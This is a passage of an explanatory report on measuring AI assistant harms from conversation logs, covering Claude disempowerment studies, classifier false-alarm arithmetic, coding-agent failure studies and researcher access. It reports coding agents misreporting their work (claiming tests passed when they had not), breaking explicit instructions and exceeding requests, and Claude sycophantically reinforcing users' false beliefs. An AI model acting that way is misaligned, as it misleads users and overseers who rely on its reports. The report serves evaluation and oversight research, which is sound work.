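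Sycophancy was the usual cause of potential reality distortion. Claude would agree with a user's suspicion, the user would build on it, and Claude would agree again. Outright fabrication was rare. Potential action distortion often came from messages that Claude wrote in full for users to send to partners or relatives.

The researchers also searched for signs that harm had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and most of them still held it when the conversation ended. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then returned to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

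Two of this report's risks appear in the study as "amplifying factors", which include emotional attachment to the AI and difficulty coping without it. Conversations that scored higher on these factors also tended to score higher on potential for distortion. But the same model made both ratings from the same transcript, so it may have given a generally worrying conversation high scores on everything.

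### Higher ratings and a rising trend

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. They also rated conversations above average when someone seemed to have adopted a false belief, but gave much lower ratings when there were signs of regretted actions. A company that relied on ratings would therefore miss users who had come to believe something false, though it would notice those who regretted an action.

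This fits the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic replies, but it is weaker evidence because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, which users may have found useful in other ways.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers train to predict which replies people will like and then use to train chatbots. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model didn't favour such replies, but training a chatbot with it would do little to reduce them.

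Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used rated conversations to look for a trend. They sampled more than 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before then, but the rise took several months, so the new models are unlikely to explain all of it.

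The mix of conversations that people choose to rate may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 worrying ones and 500 complaints about simple errors. If a better model halves the complaints, the worrying share rises from 5% to 6.7%, even though the number of worrying conversations stays the same. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The study can't separate these explanations.

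### When most alarms are false

Even a good classifier will mostly raise false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is truly harmful. The classifier has 90% sensitivity, which means that it flags 90% of harmful conversations, and 99% specificity, which means that it correctly passes 99% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would give these results:

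| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 1.1% of conversations, but only 900 of its 10,890 flags (8%) are correct. A company that published 1.1% as its rate of harmful conversations would overstate the true rate elevenfold. If half of all conversations were harmful, 99% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

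Trends are even easier to misread. If the true rate of harm doubled to 2 in 1,000, the share of flagged conversations would rise from 1.09% to 1.18%. If the rate of harm stayed the same but specificity fell from 99% to 98.9%, the share would rise to 1.19%. New slang or more role-play could lower the classifier's specificity that much, so the company should recheck the classifier's accuracy every time it compares two periods.

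The classifier in the Claude study must have had far better specificity than this. It rated reality distortion as severe in only 0.076% of conversations, so its specificity was above 99.9% even if every one of those ratings was wrong. But that doesn't show how many of the roughly 1,140 severe ratings were right, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to show it either.

The clusters show some of the errors. Among conversations labelled as users treating Claude as an authority, the second most common pattern was users making Claude call them "Master". Some others only contained code comments such as "Problem solved, my master". Someone who saw only the totals would have counted all of these as users submitting to Claude.

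The most direct check is to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations, with the users' permission. If they read 200 from the table above, they should find about 17 harmful ones, and their estimate of the share of flags that are correct would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Harmful conversations that the classifier missed are much harder to find, because they make up only one in every 9,891 unflagged conversations. Reading the conversations that the classifier almost flagged would be more efficient than reading a random sample of the unflagged ones.

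A second classifier can also recheck the flags. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it will keep 810 of the 900 correct flags and only about 100 of the 9,990 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags will be right. In practice, both classifiers may misclassify the same role-play, which would make the gain smaller.

### Misalignment that users object to

Users' objections in conversation logs can also indicate problems. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used them to study misalignment in 20,574 sessions with coding agents, which edit files and run commands for programmers, in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They counted an episode only if the agent departed from the programmer's instructions or intentions and the programmer then corrected it or pushed back.

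GPT-5.4 found 29,896 possible episodes. A second pass with the same model rejected nearly half because the transcript didn't support them, which left 16,118. Two experts read 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The table shows how often each type of failure occurred. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could involve several types.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
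|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 27% | Built endless scrolling instead of separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Claimed that tests had passed when they hadn't |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Broke a feature that had worked before |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 12% | Blamed stored data for a fault in one file |
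| Did more than the programmer asked | 10% | Took a question as permission to change code |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 3% | Used the wrong file path |

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the programmer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting unsaved work. These figures are rough, because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

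The transcript showed the problem being resolved in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the programmer objected. In 5.5% the programmer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. The last figure was almost bound to be low, because Tang and colleagues don't count an episode if the agent fixes an error before the programmer says anything. It is therefore weak evidence that agents rarely catch their own mistakes.

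Episodes became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of them. Misreporting is especially likely to cause over-reliance, because a programmer who reads that the tests have passed has less reason to run them.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, describe a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions, an early version of which supplied some of the sessions in the previous study. They sort pushback into three categories:

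- A correction supplies missing information or redirects the agent, for example by pointing out a data field that it overlooked.
- A rejection refuses or undoes the agent's work.
- A failure report tells the agent that its output is wrong or doesn't work.

In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Including interruptions, when a user stops the agent mid-task, raised the total to 50.2%. People also correct colleagues who are doing roughly what they want, so these figures don't show that half of the agent's work was misaligned. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users may have made some of these corrections because it didn't ask when it should have.

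Friction is also common outside programming. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found it in 49.7% of 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The paper defines friction as anything that slows the user's progress, including vague requests, misunderstandings and wrong answers. The user alone caused 19.4% of it and the model alone 38.6%. In the other 42.0%, problems on both sides compounded each other, typically because the user left something out and the model guessed wrong.

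When users challenged the model's reasoning, the friction led to progress in 81.5% of conversations. Correcting a misunderstanding directly was more effective than rewording the request. However, users chose how to respond, and people who challenge a model may simply know more about the subject.

The study's classifiers had little independent testing. For each measure, the researchers compared a model's ratings with their own on ten public conversations. The ratings matched 56% of the time at first, so the researchers revised the model's instructions until every rating matched. This agreement doesn't show how the instructions would perform on new conversations, because the researchers had tuned them to those ten.

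### What nobody objects to

Counts of pushback include only the divergence that users noticed and mentioned. Suppose the doctor asks about her breathless patient, the assistant never raises the possibility of a clot, and she thanks it and prescribes an inhaler. Her conversation would look like a success. The model in the friction study could also flag a wrong answer that the user accepted, but it would have to recognise the error from the transcript, and the doctor may never have mentioned the patient's swollen calf.

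SWE-chat suggests that similar rates of user pushback don't guarantee similar code quality. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the programmer saved to the project, users pushed back about as often as in other sessions. Yet an automated scan found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in these sessions, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it all. The projects may have differed in other ways, and such scans can raise false alarms.

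Missing complaints can also distort the ranking of failures. Tang and colleagues point out that programmers often fix small coding errors without mentioning them, but tend to object when an agent ignores an instruction. Faulty code may therefore be more common than their table suggests. An evaluator could check this by having experts review a random sample of sessions in which nobody objected.

Similarly, if users push back less after a product update, the assistant may have improved or they may have stopped checking its answers.

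### What happens after the conversation

Logs don't show what users did next, what they believed, or what would have happened without the assistant. The doctor's transcript ends before she writes the prescription. She may have ordered a scan against the assistant's advice, and she may have settled on asthma before consulting the assistant.

Linking the log to a later record can fill the first gap. SWE-chat does this by comparing the code an agent wrote with the code the programmer saved to the project. Only 59.4% of the agent's code survived. The programmer deleted most of the rest, and the agent or the programmer rewrote the remainder. A deletion can reveal dissatisfaction that the programmer never expressed in the chat. SWE-chat never receives sessions that users abandon completely, so the true survival rate is probably lower.

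Surveys can help with the second gap. With users' permission, a company could question a random sample of them immediately after a conversation and again a week later, then link their answers to the transcripts. It could ask the doctor what she decided, whether she had checked the advice, and whether she believes the assistant will remember her patient. The sample should include both flagged and unflagged conversations, so that the company can test whether the flags predict what happened to users. The questions should cover facts the evaluator can check, because people don't recognise their own false beliefs as false.

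The company could learn what would have happened otherwise by randomising a change to the product. For example, when someone asks whether to leave a partner, one version could first ask what matters to them, while the other answers as usual. Keeping each person on the same version would also let the company see effects that build up over several conversations. Sharma and colleagues, who studied each conversation in isolation, recommend randomised trials and research that follows users across conversations.

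Such a trial has to be very large if the harm is rare. Suppose the change halves the rate of harmful conversations from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. With a perfect classifier and one conversation per person, the company would need about 47,000 people in each group for 80% power. With the classifier in the table above, it would need about 840,000 in each group, because false alarms would make the difference much harder to detect. Few organisations other than a chatbot's developer could run a trial that size. The developer could reduce the number of people needed by testing the change only in conversations about relationships, where problems are more common.

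### Who can examine the logs

The most complete records belong to the companies that run the chatbots. For the friction study, Shao and colleagues at Stanford chose the questions, and Anthropic ran the analysis. The Stanford researchers received descriptions and counts for groups of conversations, but couldn't read any of the conversations or check how the model had classified them. Anthropic had also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, less than 5% of the total. Privacy justifies most of these limits, but they leave outside researchers dependent on the company whose product they are studying.

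Both coding studies used public logs. Programmers had chosen to publish their sessions alongside their code, and Baumann and colleagues used software to remove names, email addresses, phone numbers and passwords before releasing the sessions. Other researchers can check the results, but the people who publish are unusual. About 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat come from the company that makes the recording tool. Few people would publish a conversation about their marriage, so outsiders have the best access to conversations about software development and the worst access to those about relationships. The Claude study found the most potential for disempowerment in conversations about relationships and little in those about software development.

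Sharma and colleagues have published their classification instructions, which other companies could use on their own logs. Outside auditors could also test a company's classifier without seeing private data, by writing a mix of harmful and harmless conversations and asking the company to classify them. If the classifier flagged none of 3,000 harmless conversations, its false-alarm rate would probably be below 0.1%. The auditors should include role-play, jokes and code comments among the harmless conversations, because a classifier that handles tidy examples correctly may still fail on real ones.
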